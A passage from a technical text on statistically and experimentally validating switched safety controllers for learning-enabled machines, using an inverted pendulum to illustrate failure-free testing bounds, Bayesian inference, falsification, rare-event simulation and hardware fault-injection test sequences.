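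Discarding runs has a similar effect. If the pendulum had dropped once in 51 runs and the researchers had excluded that run because of a loose cable, they would have reported a bound of 5.8% instead of 9.0%. Some exclusions are reasonable, but researchers should fix the rule before they see the results. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of robots that practise without resets, treats attempts shorter than 2 seconds as invalid because no controller could complete the task that fast. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the attempts, but they disclose this and report how including the excluded attempts would change the results. On an unstable plant, the same rule could remove the failures the test is supposed to count, because a short pendulum can fall in less than 2 seconds.

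Some failure-free trials don't test the controller. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) excluded 5 of its 200 simulated scenarios from every evaluation because they counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot's controller had meaningfully acted. Otherwise, a controller that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The equivalent for a tandem controller is a trial with no hand-over, which may still count towards a claim about failures per hour but not towards one about recovery.

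After a repair, the count of failure-free trials usually restarts at zero. Salako and Zhao describe this practice for nuclear protection systems. If the system fails during the test, engineers take it out of use, correct the fault, and resume the test with a new series of demands. The repaired system is a different one, and the repair may have introduced a new fault, so reusing the earlier record requires a separate argument.

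Even if the trials restart after each repair, a machine can pass by chance if it is tested often enough. If none of the repairs makes any difference, a machine whose failure rate is right at the claimed limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, and after 14 attempts the chance that it has passed at least once is over 50%. A test report should therefore include the failed attempts. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers a related problem, that developers may have tuned a system to pass the test. The developers of a tandem controller could do this by narrowing the switching limits until nothing fails. This may make the controller safer, but the test result applies only to the narrower limits.

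### Allowing for failures

A test plan can allow for failures from the start. With $k$ failures in $n$ independent trials, the exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of $p$ for which $k$ or fewer failures have a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

If one of 50 runs fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 9.1%. To show that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, a team could use any of the following rules, as long as it chooses one before the first trial.

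| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that a machine ten times better than the claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% |

Allowing one failure requires about 58% more trials, but it makes a good machine much less likely to fail the test by chance. The extra trials make sense for a simulation or a cheap laboratory pendulum. If a failure would destroy the machine or injure someone, most teams will stop to find the cause, so the zero-failure rule is the natural choice.

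If the team wants to check the results as they arrive, it can use a sequential test. Let $p_0$ be the claimed limit and $p_1$ a lower failure probability that the engineers hope the machine achieves. The evidence score starts at 1, and after each trial the team multiplies it by

$$\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ if the trial was clean},\qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ if it failed}.$$

The machine passes when its score reaches 20. If its true failure probability is $p_0$ or higher, the expected score never rises, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the score after every trial and decide whether to continue.

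With $p_0$ at 1 in 1,000 and $p_1$ at 1 in 10,000, the machine passes after 3,327 clean trials, and each failure raises that requirement by about 2,560. If nothing fails, the team needs 11% more trials than in the fixed test, but it may continue after a failure without invalidating the result.

Snyder and colleagues use the same principle to compare two robot controllers, with up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods that fix the number in advance. Early stopping can't shorten a test that must show failures are rare, because no test at 95% confidence can accept that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials after fewer than 2,995 failure-free trials. If fewer were required, a machine with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass more than 5% of the time. Early stopping saves the most trials when the machine is bad, since a few early failures can show that it cannot pass.

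Snyder and colleagues needed fewer trials partly because they scored how much of the task a robot completed, not just whether it succeeded. According to Abuelsamen, graded scores let them establish in 18 trials a difference that would take 80 trials with success or failure alone. Testers of a tandem controller could similarly record how close each hand-over came to the edge of the recoverable set. They could then show quickly that one version of the switch leaves a larger average margin than another, but they would learn little from the average about the one hand-over in 10,000 that comes too late. Abuelsamen also notes that a team that stops early has to report a confidence sequence, which remains valid at every stopping time, instead of the usual interval for a fixed number of trials.

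### Prior knowledge and conservative Bayesian inference

The methods so far don't use anything the engineers knew before the test. Even a proof that the switching limits are sound doesn't reduce the number of trials required. Bayesian methods can use such knowledge. They treat the failure probability $p$ as uncertain and give it a prior distribution, which describes what the engineers believed before the test. After $n$ clean trials, the engineers multiply the prior by $(1-p)^n$ and rescale it to obtain the posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the machine meets the claim.

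With few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Engineers commonly use one of two priors when they have no specific knowledge of the system, in this case a pendulum. A uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, gives a 95% bound of 5.7% after 50 clean runs, almost the same as the earlier figure. The Jeffreys prior gives just under 4%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers give only a partial prior, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than a target $\epsilon$. The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and reports the one with the most pessimistic result. For a clean record, this worst case puts the 90% exactly at $\epsilon$ and the other 10% just above the claimed limit $p_0$. With prior confidence $\theta$, a posterior confidence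 of 95% then takes

$$n=\frac{\ln\left(19\,\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1-\epsilon}{1-p_0}\right)}$$

clean trials. The table applies this to a limit of 1 in 1,000 per hand-over, with a target of 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence in the target before the test | Clean hand-overs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows that the approach depends heavily on where the prior confidence comes from, which is its weakness, because someone who is already 95% sure doesn't need a test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults, and lowering it somewhat for doubts about the data. For tandem controllers, that history is short and mixed. Desai and colleagues' drone, for example, crashed 34 times despite its safety theorem.

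Zhao and colleagues' main example is the self-driving car. The standard method requires a fleet to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million with 10% prior confidence. The 90% confidence could be justified if a simple, verified safety system stands behind the learned driving software, as it does in a tandem controller.

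One failure can remove most of this advantage. For a stricter limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles, the formula gives 186 million miles without a fatality at 90% prior confidence. With one fatality, Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.9 billion miles, about 21 times as many. The increase is so large because the engineers were 90% confident only that the failure rate was at or below their target. In the worst case, all of that 90% probability is on a car that almost never fails, and a single fatality makes such a car very unlikely.

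If the trials may not be independent, a longer failure-free record can eventually lower confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao let the engineers assign some prior probability to the trials being positively correlated. In one of their examples, the engineers are 75% confident that a protection system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands, and want to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. As failure-free trials accumulate, the conservative confidence that the system meets this target first rises and then falls. Even a system that meets the target should fail at some point in several million independent tests. If it never does, the tests may have been too easy, or the instruments may be missing the failures. A few isolated failures can therefore support more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can produce a failure and the instruments can detect it.

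The decline disappears if the system may be entirely free of faults, but the confidence still has a ceiling. With prior confidence $\theta$ in a perfect system and $\phi$ in positive correlation between trials, Salako and Zhao's result puts that ceiling at about $\theta/(\theta+\phi)$, however long the test continues. If $\theta$ is 70% and $\phi$ is 10%, the confidence cannot exceed 87.5%. Reaching 95% would require $\phi$ to be below 3.7%. Evidence that the trials are independent and that the instruments detect every failure can then raise confidence more than another million trials would.

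Some priors lead to less pessimistic results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives a conservative result that allows for dependence and finds it close to the result for independent tests. The harm from assuming independence depends on what else the engineers can justify about the failure probability.

### Numerical safety targets and the limits of testing

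Industrial safety targets are much stricter than 1 in 1,000. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets failure limits for four safety integrity levels. The limits apply per demand if a system has to act no more than once a year, and per hour if it acts more often or continuously. Salako and Zhao use the strictest per-demand limit, fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, for their protection system. For large civil aircraft, regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

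| Target | Limit | Clean record needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 level 1, rare demands | 1 in 10 demands | 29 demands |
| IEC 61508 level 4, rare demands | 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 demands |
| IEC 61508 level 1, frequent demands | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| IEC 61508 level 4, frequent demands | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |
| Civil aviation, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion flight hours | 342,000 years |

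A tandem controller that is still learning may hand over several times an hour, so the hourly limits apply. At ten hand-overs an hour, even level 1 allows only one failure per million hand-overs. Showing this takes about 3 million hand-overs without a failure, and level 4 would take about 3 billion.

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing cannot establish such figures. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* argued that the amount of failure-free operation needed is infeasible. It also gave the rule of thumb that, without strong prior knowledge, a program that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached the same conclusion and argued that using two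 independently written programs does not avoid the problem. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the probabilities gives a very low chance of joint failure, but this is valid only if the programs fail independently, and demonstrating that would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of failure-free testing needed, but not by enough at the strictest targets. Even if engineers are 90% confident that an aircraft system fails 100 times less often than once in a billion hours, conservative Bayesian inference still requires about 755 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

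Another reply is that a very simple system may have no design faults, so its probability of failing from one would be zero. Engineers could argue for this from proofs and inspection instead of counting hours. This is plausible for the switch and the safe controller of a tandem because both are small, but the argument doesn't cover hardware failures such as a motor burning out. For software, the standards similarly prescribe stricter development and verification methods as the target failure rate gets lower, and don't require anyone to demonstrate that rate by testing.

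Engineers can also split the hourly failure rate into two parts they can measure. If hand-overs occur less than once in 10,000 hours and fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them fail, the combined rate meets the limit of 1 failure in 100 million hours. Testing the first part takes about 30,000 hours without a hand-over, which ten machines could collect in about four months. Testing the second takes about 30,000 hand-overs without a failure. Failures without a hand-over, such as a burnt-out motor, need separate evidence, and a hand-over that the switch missed has to count as a failed one.

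Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying the failure probabilities of two programs does not apply directly, because this calculation does not multiply them. However, it assumes that the hand-overs in the test resemble those in service. During training, most hand-overs happen because the learning controller is bad. Once it is good enough to need the safe controller only once in 10,000 hours, the remaining hand-overs will probably come from gusts, worn parts or faulty sensors, which are also the conditions in which a recovery is most likely to fail. Thirty thousand successful hand-overs from early training could include none with these causes.

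## Searching for failures in simulation

In a simulation, testers can start the pendulum in any state, let the learning controller issue any commands, and replay a crash as often as they like. They can therefore create a difficult hand-over without waiting for a gust or a faulty sensor to cause one. Many simulated tests instead run the system as it would normally run and count the failures.

### Why ordinary runs are weak evidence

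Ordinary runs rarely reach the states from which recovery is hard. If the pendulum visited all parts of the box of switching limits equally often, all four variables would be in the outer tenth of their range only once in 10,000 visits. Recovery is hardest in the two corners where the cart is moving outwards and the rod is leaning and falling in the same direction, and the pendulum would be near one of these once in 80,000 visits. These visits must be even rarer in the real study, because every trial starts near the centre and the pendulum usually crosses one of the limits before it gets near a corner.

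A controller that never fails in short simulations can still fail in longer ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) trained a neural network to move a simulated cart to the right while keeping its pole within 8.6 degrees of upright. Without any backup, the network stayed safe in all 100 random runs of 200 time steps. When the same network ran for 1,000 steps, its safety probability fell to essentially zero. Bastani defines this probability as the share of visited states that are safe, but that share could hardly fall below 20% if the first 200 steps were still safe, so the figure probably counts whole runs. The first 100 runs support an upper confidence bound of about 3% on the failure rate, but only for runs of 200 steps.

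Bastani also tested a tandem version, whose switch accepts a command only if a simulation shows that the backup controller could still recover afterwards. This version stayed at 100% in both tests, but the switch and the test used the same equations, as in the Neural Simplex experiments.

### A test order for the pendulum

It makes sense to test the safe controller alone first, because a failure then has only a few possible causes. Testers start it at each of the 16 corners of the box, which are the combinations of upper and lower limits. For a rod with an equivalent length of half a metre and a cart that can accelerate at 5 m/s², the recoverability formula rules out recovery from the eight corners where the rod leans and falls in the same direction, so the simulator is wrong if it shows a recovery from any of them. Recovery from the other eight depends on the rail and the safe controller's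 gains, so those corners need a simulation.

For an exactly linear plant with the best possible safe controller, recovery from all 16 corners would imply recovery from the whole box. Every state in the box is a weighted average of the corners, and the same weighted average of the successful commands would recover it. This is not guaranteed for an LQG controller with a saturating motor, so testers also need to simulate recovery from states on the faces. With 21 values per variable, the surface of the box has 64,160 grid points. At 10 milliseconds per simulated recovery, testing them all takes about 11 minutes.

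Each start also needs an initial estimate for the Kalman filter, and testers should repeat the runs with a wrong estimate. If the program gives the filter the safe controller's command while the learning controller is driving the motor, the estimate will be wrong at the hand-over.

Next, testers switch on the whole tandem and replace the learning controller with one that pushes towards failure. The obvious attack, driving the cart at full force away from the side to which the rod is falling, is weak because the cart quickly breaks its speed limit. Starting from rest and accelerating at 5 m/s², the cart passes the 20 cm/s limit after 0.04 seconds, when $z$, the combination of lean and falling speed from the earlier sections, is only 0.10. Recovery then takes an acceleration of about 1 m/s².

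A less direct attack does more damage. It lets the rod lean by 3.4 degrees, moves the cart under it until the cart reaches almost 20 cm/s, and then reverses at full force. The cart now takes twice as long to reach the opposite speed limit. At the hand-over, $z$ is 0.30, and recovery requires an acceleration of about 3 m/s². The worst sequence of commands is not obvious even on this small plant, which is a good reason to search for it by computer.

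Old versions of the learning controller can also help testers find failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a system in training fails more easily than the finished version, but in related ways. A genetic algorithm produces thousands of such controllers, which testers can save.

The last step is to vary the plant's delay, friction, mass, sensor offset, noise and motor saturation. Testers have to vary these together because their effects add up. For example, suppose the hand-over again happens at a measured $z$ of 0.30. Without faults, the cart can recover the rod from values up to 0.51. A delay of 30 ms, a motor 20% weaker than expected and an error of 2 degrees in the measured $z$ together lower this limit to 0.27, and the rod falls. Any two of these faults leave the limit above 0.30,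 so tests that change only one or two values at a time would miss the failure.

Giving each of the six parameters a low, a normal and a high value produces 729 versions of the plant. Testing recovery from all 16 corners in every version would take 11,664 runs. Sazonov and colleagues report no runs in which they changed any of these values.

### Falsification

Falsification is an automatic search for an input that makes the system break a stated safety requirement. It treats the system as a black box, so it needs a simulator but no equations.

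The tester first reduces each run to a list of numbers. For the pendulum, this could be 20 motor voltages for one second of the learning controller, four starting values and six plant parameters, or 30 numbers in all, each with a permitted range. The search also needs a safety margin that tells it how close a run came to failure. With $\theta_{max}$ as the angle that counts as a drop and $R$ as the distance from the centre to the end of the rail, a simple choice is

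$$m=\min_t\;\min\left(1-\frac{|\theta(t)|}{\theta_{max}},\;1-\frac{|r(t)|}{R}\right).$$

The margin is positive if the run was safe and zero or negative if the pendulum failed. Dividing by the limits keeps the variable with the largest numerical values from dominating the margin, a risk Corso and colleagues warn about.

The search then looks for the input with the smallest $m$:

1. Draw some inputs at random, simulate them and compute their margins.
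2. Propose new inputs by changing or combining those with the smallest margins.
3. Simulate these and keep the ones that reduce the margin. Now and then, keep a worse one, so that the search can leave a dead end.
4. Stop when a run fails or the computing budget runs out.

The search returns either a counterexample, which anyone can replay, or the smallest margin it found. The algorithms differ mainly in how they choose inputs. Simulated annealing accepts an input that raises the margin from $m$ to $m'$ with probability $e^{-\beta(m'-m)}$, so a larger $\beta$ makes acceptance less likely. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the margins found so far and uses it to choose the next input, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

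Genetic algorithms can also search for failures, and the pendulum study already used one. If its score rewarded small safety margins instead of good balancing, the same program would evolve networks that bring the pendulum closer to failure despite the switch and the safe controller.

On an unstable plant, the margin above gives the search little guidance if it depends on angle alone, because a rod can be beyond recovery while leaning only a few degrees. Measuring how close the state came to the edge of the recoverable set gives earlier guidance, but the tester should still count a failure only when the rod drops or the cart hits the end of its track.

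Restricting the inputs can also help the search. Corso and colleagues describe Las Vegas tree search, an algorithm that is biased toward extreme, long-lasting disturbances because these are more likely to cause a failure. If the learning controller may only choose between 0 and 5 volts in each of the 20 intervals, there are about a million sequences from a given start, and a computer can try them all in three hours. But the less direct attack described above used a moderate force for part of the time, which coarse switching between extremes can only approximate.

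Any counterexample counts against the conditional guarantee, however strange the voltages are. For gusts and sensor noise, likelihood also matters, because a search that can choose any gust will eventually find one strong enough to knock the rod over, and the designer learns nothing new from that failure.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead of just any failure. It needs a simulator that can advance one step at a time, a definition of failure, a time limit and a probability model of the disturbances. At each step $t$, the search chooses a disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives a reward:

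$$R_t=\begin{cases}\log f(x_t\mid s_t)&\text{while the run continues}\\0&\text{if the plant fails}\\-\Lambda&\text{if time runs out without a failure}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of the disturbance and $\Lambda$ is a large penalty. Adding the logarithms over a run gives the log-likelihood of its disturbance sequence. If $\Lambda$ is large enough, every run that fails scores higher than any run that doesn't, and the most likely failure scores highest.

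One common method for this search is Monte Carlo tree search, which also plays board games. It stores the disturbances tried so far as a branching tree and repeats four steps:

1. From the start of the run, follow the branch that looks most promising.
2. Where the branch ends, add a new disturbance.
3. Simulate the rest of the run with randomly chosen disturbances.
4. Use the total reward to update the estimated value of every disturbance on that branch.

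The search returns the most likely failure sequence it found and its likelihood. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, because the sequence of disturbances alone identifies each point in the tree.

A small example shows what such a search can add. Suppose five random knocks hit the rod too quickly for the controller to respond between them, and the rod falls if they add up to five standard deviations of a single knock. One knock of that size, with the other four at zero, causes a failure. So do five knocks of one standard deviation each, and this sequence has a probability density about 22,000 times higher. A tester who considered only the single large knock would put the risk at about one in 3.5 million per knock, but the chance that the five knocks together exceed the limit is 1.3%.

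The learning controller has no natural probability model because its commands depend on how far training has progressed. It is therefore safer to let the search choose those commands freely and apply the likelihood only to the disturbances.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search that finds no failure does not provide an upper confidence bound on the failure probability. The $3/n$ rule from the previous section requires independent runs that represent service conditions, while a search concentrates on unusual conditions and uses earlier runs to choose later ones. Ten thousand search runs may be a much harder test than ten thousand ordinary ones, but nobody can convert them into a failure probability.

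A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that failures are impossible. Corso and colleagues describe several measures of how thoroughly a search has covered the input space. One is based on dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no tested point. This measure is informative for the pendulum's four starting values but of little use for all 30 inputs, which have more than a billion combinations of highest and lowest values alone.

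Testers can, however, check the search by weakening the simulated motor until the safe controller is certain to fail from some states in the box, then counting how many runs the search needs to find a failure. If the search misses these planted failures, finding none with the normal motor is very weak evidence of safety. The evidence is stronger if the search finds the planted failures quickly and several different algorithms then find none in the normal system, though it still depends on how closely the planted failures resemble real ones.

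Miller and colleagues found that a few well-chosen starting conditions can reveal what random tests miss. They compared three switches in simulated vehicles, including a car with adaptive cruise control that must keep its distance from the car in front. Two of the switches looked ahead, one by simulation and the other by reachability analysis, and the third was a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. For each vehicle with a single follower, they tried three combinations of starting position and speed.

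| Switch for cruise control | Failures from 3 chosen starts | Failures in 100 random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2 | not reported |
| Reachability analysis | 1 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0 |

The reachability switch did not fail in 100 random scenarios but failed from one of three chosen starting states. Miller and colleagues attribute such failures to switches that check for unsafe states but not for unrecoverable ones. This doesn't fully explain the result, because they say they used a recoverable set for cruise control. The starting state may have been outside that set, where the safety proof for such a switch doesn't apply. The failure was avoidable, though, because the trained network stayed safe from the same state. The trained network's lack of failures is also limited evidence, because three starting states are too few to count as a search and 100 random scenarios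 without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

When a search finds a failure, testers first have to check that it isn't an error in the simulator. A real failure can help them set the switching limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes observed failure modes and calibrated thresholds as what testing contributes to a Simplex design. After changing the limits, testers need to repeat the whole search, because hand-overs will now happen in different states.

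### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Some disturbances have no upper bound, so failures exist, and simulation has to be used to estimate how often they happen. Plain sampling draws disturbances as they would occur in service and counts the failures. With $n$ independent runs and a small failure probability $p$, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{pn}$. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about $100/p$ runs, or 100 million if $p$ is one in a million. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, a research talk from 2025, estimates that the simulation needed for aircraft-level safety would take five years with 16 simulations running in parallel.

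Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures common in the test and then correcting for it. The tester draws disturbances from a different density $q(x)$ and gives each failure a weight equal to the ratio of its density in service, $f(x)$, to its density in the test:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}.$$

The last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ is positive wherever a failure can occur.

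Consider a single knock to the rod, measured in standard deviations and normally distributed around zero, and suppose that the rod falls whenever the knock exceeds 4.75. The exact failure probability is 1.02 in a million. The tester now samples from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead, with the same spread, so that about half the runs fail. The weight of a failure at $x$ is

$$\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}=e^{-4.75x+4.75^2/2},$$

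which is at most 0.0000126. For this choice, the variance of one weighted result is about 5.4 times the square of the failure probability. A relative error of 10% therefore takes $5.4/0.1^2$, or about 540 runs, instead of 100 million.

The method can also give a badly wrong answer without warning. Suppose the rod also falls if a knock from the other side is stronger than 4 standard deviations, perhaps because a cable pulls on the cart. The true failure probability is about 33 in a million. But a test centred on 4.75 has practically no chance of drawing a value below −4, so its estimate is still about 1 in a million, 32 times too low, with an apparent error of 10%. The formula is still correct on average, but only because a run that will never happen in practice would have a weight of about $10^{13}$.

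Sampling half the knocks around 4.75 and half around −4 would solve the problem, with about 940 runs needed for an error of 10%, but the tester has to know that both failure regions exist. Falsification and adaptive stress testing from many different starts can help find them. A batch of ordinary runs is another useful check. In this example, 100,000 ordinary runs would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with about 10% if the failure probability were really one in a million.

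A real test has many disturbances, which makes it harder to choose where to sample. The cross-entropy method chooses in stages: it simulates a batch, keeps the runs with the smallest safety margins (often 1% to 20% of the batch), fits a distribution to their disturbances, and draws the next batch from that distribution. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) develops sampling distributions that depend on the current state. This seems well suited to a pendulum, since a push that is harmless when the rod is upright can cause a failure near the edge of the recoverable set.

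Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, divides the rare failure into a series of less rare steps. The tester simulates 1,000 runs, say, and keeps the 100 with the smallest margins. Small random changes to these produce 1,000 new runs, all at least as close to failure as the worst of the 900 discarded runs, meaning the one with the smallest margin. The changes follow a rule that preserves the relative likelihood of the disturbances. If each round reaches a level that one run in ten from the previous level would reach, then six rounds correspond to

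$$0.1^6=\text{1 in a million}.$$

With 6,000 runs, the error is at least 23%, and reducing it to 10% takes at least 32,000 runs. These figures are minimums because runs that descend from the same ancestor resemble each other, which increases the error. Both run counts are far more than the 540 above but far less than 100 million, and the tester doesn't need to choose a sampling distribution by hand.

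Subset simulation can also miss a failure region if all the runs kept in an early round lead towards a different one, and it needs a margin that shrinks gradually before a failure. A rod that leans further and further provides this, but a computer that suddenly fails to run the safe controller, as in the drone crashes described earlier, may not.

*Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook whose electronic edition is due in November 2026, covers falsification, failure probability estimation, reachability analysis and runtime monitoring. All the estimation methods depend on the disturbance model. If the knocks in the example were 10% stronger on average than the tester assumed, the failure probability would be nearly eight times higher. Measuring the actual knocks for a few days might correct the estimate, but another million simulated runs would not.

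## Testing the hand-over on hardware

Tests on the real machine can correct a simulation's disturbance model, and they include any friction, flexible parts and computer delays that the simulation left out. But every trial takes time, and a failed one can break the machine. Testers therefore begin with easy hand-overs and make them harder in steps, so that a failure at any step has only a few possible causes.

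### Protecting the machine and recording each hand-over

The examples below use the half-metre rod from the earlier sections, on a cart that can accelerate at 4 m/s². This cart can recover the rod as long as $z$, the combination of lean and falling speed, stays below 23 degrees. The switch acts when $z$ reaches 12 degrees, to allow for delay, outside pushes and sensor errors.

The machine's protection should not depend on any part under test, and it should not act while the safe controller could still recover. On a pendulum, a padded bar on each side can catch the rod. In the linear model, a rod that started near upright and now leans more than 23 degrees can no longer be recovered, so bars at 25 degrees never interfere with a recovery. Testers count every contact with a bar as a failure, even if nothing breaks.

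The cart needs separate protection, which can come from switches near the ends of the rail that cut the motor without going through the computer. The rod then drops onto a bar, but the cart is saved. Akella, Anderson and Lovell (2019), in *Set-Based Adaptive Safety Control*, built a software override for a control course at Berkeley, where students' controllers sometimes drove the cart into the wall at full speed. When the cart's position and speed leave a precomputed safe set, the override drives the cart to a fixed point and shuts the system down. By their model, a cart at its top speed of 1.3 m/s needs about 7 cm to stop with the braking voltage their code allows.

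Akella and colleagues also calculated a safe set that included the rod, but it left too little usable track, so the final version protects only the cart. They report that this version worked without failure in all test scenarios, but they don't say how many there were.

Testers should log three quantities for every hand-over. The delay from detection to actuation is the time between the state crossing a limit and the motor force changing, which the motor current shows. The closest approach is the largest $|z|$ during the recovery, compared with the 23 degrees at which the rod is lost. The recovery time ends when the state is back in a smaller region where the learning controller may resume. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the rotary pendulum's switch calculates an index that is 0 at the upright position and 1 at the switching limit, and returns control to the network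 only when the index falls below 0.1.

A separate instrument should time the hand-over, because a computer that stalls during a hand-over also stops logging. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) measured the restart time of their control computer this way in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*. Their safe controller changed the voltage on an output pin as soon as it ran, and they timed that signal from outside the computer.

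The delay and the closest approach can also be checked against each other. If the learning controller is pushing the wrong way at full force when $z$ reaches 12 degrees, a delay of 20 ms lets $z$ grow to about 15 degrees, and a delay of 40 ms to about 19. With a delay of 63 ms, the rod can't be recovered. A hand-over with a logged delay of 20 ms and a closest approach of 19 degrees therefore points to an error in the model, the sensors or the log.

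### The test sequence

| Step | What to log in particular | Extra protection | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe controller alone | Normal spread of $z$, motor force, speed of a free fall | None beyond the bars and rail switches | A measured value lies outside the range that the safety proof assumes |
| Release from states near the limits | Closest approach and recovery time | Start at half the limit and move outwards | The closest approach exceeds its prediction by more than the agreed error |
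| Harmless learning controller | Delay from detection to actuation | Full computing load, but no dangerous commands | One delay exceeds the value used to set the limits |
| Faulty learning controllers | Cart and rod speeds at the hand-over, and all three standard quantities | Reduced motor force and tighter limits at first | The motor overheats or its delay or force drifts |
| Sensor and computing faults | Which part detected the fault, and how soon | Motor cut-off with its own sensor and power supply | The outcome differs from the one predicted in writing |

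A failure at any step stops the sequence. The testers then save the logs, try to reproduce the failure in simulation, and start the count again after the repair.

**Safe controller alone.** Testers can easily check the model at this step. With the cart clamped and the motor off, they let the rod fall from a small lean and measure how fast the lean grows. They also measure the motor's force at several speeds, because a motor like the one on Wan's pendulum exerts less force as the cart speeds up. The safe controller then balances the rod for an hour or so while someone taps the rod in both directions, which shows how much $z$ normally varies. A switch that acts at 12 degrees is well outside the normal range if $z$ varies by 1 degree, but it will sometimes act when nothing is wrong if $z$ varies by 5 degrees.

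**Release from states near the limits.** The testers hold the rod at a measured lean and let go as the safe controller starts. For a motionless rod, $z$ equals the lean. Releases at 6, 8, 10 and 12 degrees on both sides cover the range up to the switching limit, and a few releases beyond it show how much margin remains. A hand-held release can't reproduce states in which the cart and rod are moving, so a short script of motor commands brings the plant to those states before the safe controller takes over.

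Recovery time near the boundary is also a sensitive measure of motor force. At full push, the cart needs at least 0.16 seconds to bring $z$ to zero from 12 degrees, and 0.44 seconds from 20 degrees. If the motor is 10% weaker than the designer assumed, these times rise to 0.19 and 0.68 seconds. Releases at 20 degrees therefore reveal a weak motor more clearly, but they are also the most likely to end on a bar.

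Next, the testers install a copy of the safe controller in place of the learning controller and force hand-overs at random moments. The plant should hardly react. If it jerks, the likely causes are a poor state estimate or a gap in the commands during the transfer.

Because these hand-overs are harmless, this step is the best place to count late starts. One hand-over every 10 seconds gives 3,000 in a little over eight hours. If none starts late, that is enough to show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 do. The real neural network should run throughout, with its output disconnected, because the safe controller of the crashing drone described earlier may have started late when the computer was busiest. The 3,000 hand-overs provide no evidence about recovery, since the rod is almost upright in all of them.

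**Faulty learning controllers.** Each kind of fault brings the plant to the limit in a different way.

- *Full output* in one direction makes $z$ grow fastest. It crosses 12 degrees at about 157 degrees per second, so a 20 ms delay costs 3.3 degrees.
- *A frozen output* repeats the last command. If the rod was balanced at the time, that command is close to zero and the rod falls by itself. It crosses the limit at 53 degrees per second, and the same delay costs only 1.1 degrees.
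- *An alternating output* switches between full left and full right. Fast alternation mostly shakes the gearbox and disturbs the velocity estimate. Slower alternation can bring the cart to speed in one direction just before it reverses, which did the most damage in the simulated attacks. Testers should therefore try a range of periods.
- *Late commands* turn a good controller into one that oscillates more and more widely, so the plant may cross the limits on either side and at increasing speed.

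With two directions or speeds for each fault, there are eight settings. Thirty hand-overs at each setting take an hour in total if each one needs 15 seconds. If none fails, the failure probability for each setting taken by itself is below 10%. This bound is weak, but the closest approaches to the limit during the same hour provide much more information. The testers can then replay the worst command sequences that the simulation search found. Small differences grow too quickly on an unstable plant for a long replay to follow the simulated path, so each replay should start close to the limit and last only a fraction of a second.

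### Injecting sensor and computing faults

Faults in the learning controller leave the switch and the safe controller intact, but a faulty sensor or a stalled computer can disable both. Testers should write down the expected outcome of each of these faults before injecting it, because some of the tests are expected to end in failure. If the only angle sensor freezes at zero, the safe controller can no longer directly measure the rod's fall. The best result may be that a separate monitor detects the fault and cuts the motor before the machine is damaged. The safety claim must then exclude this fault, or the designer must add a second sensor.

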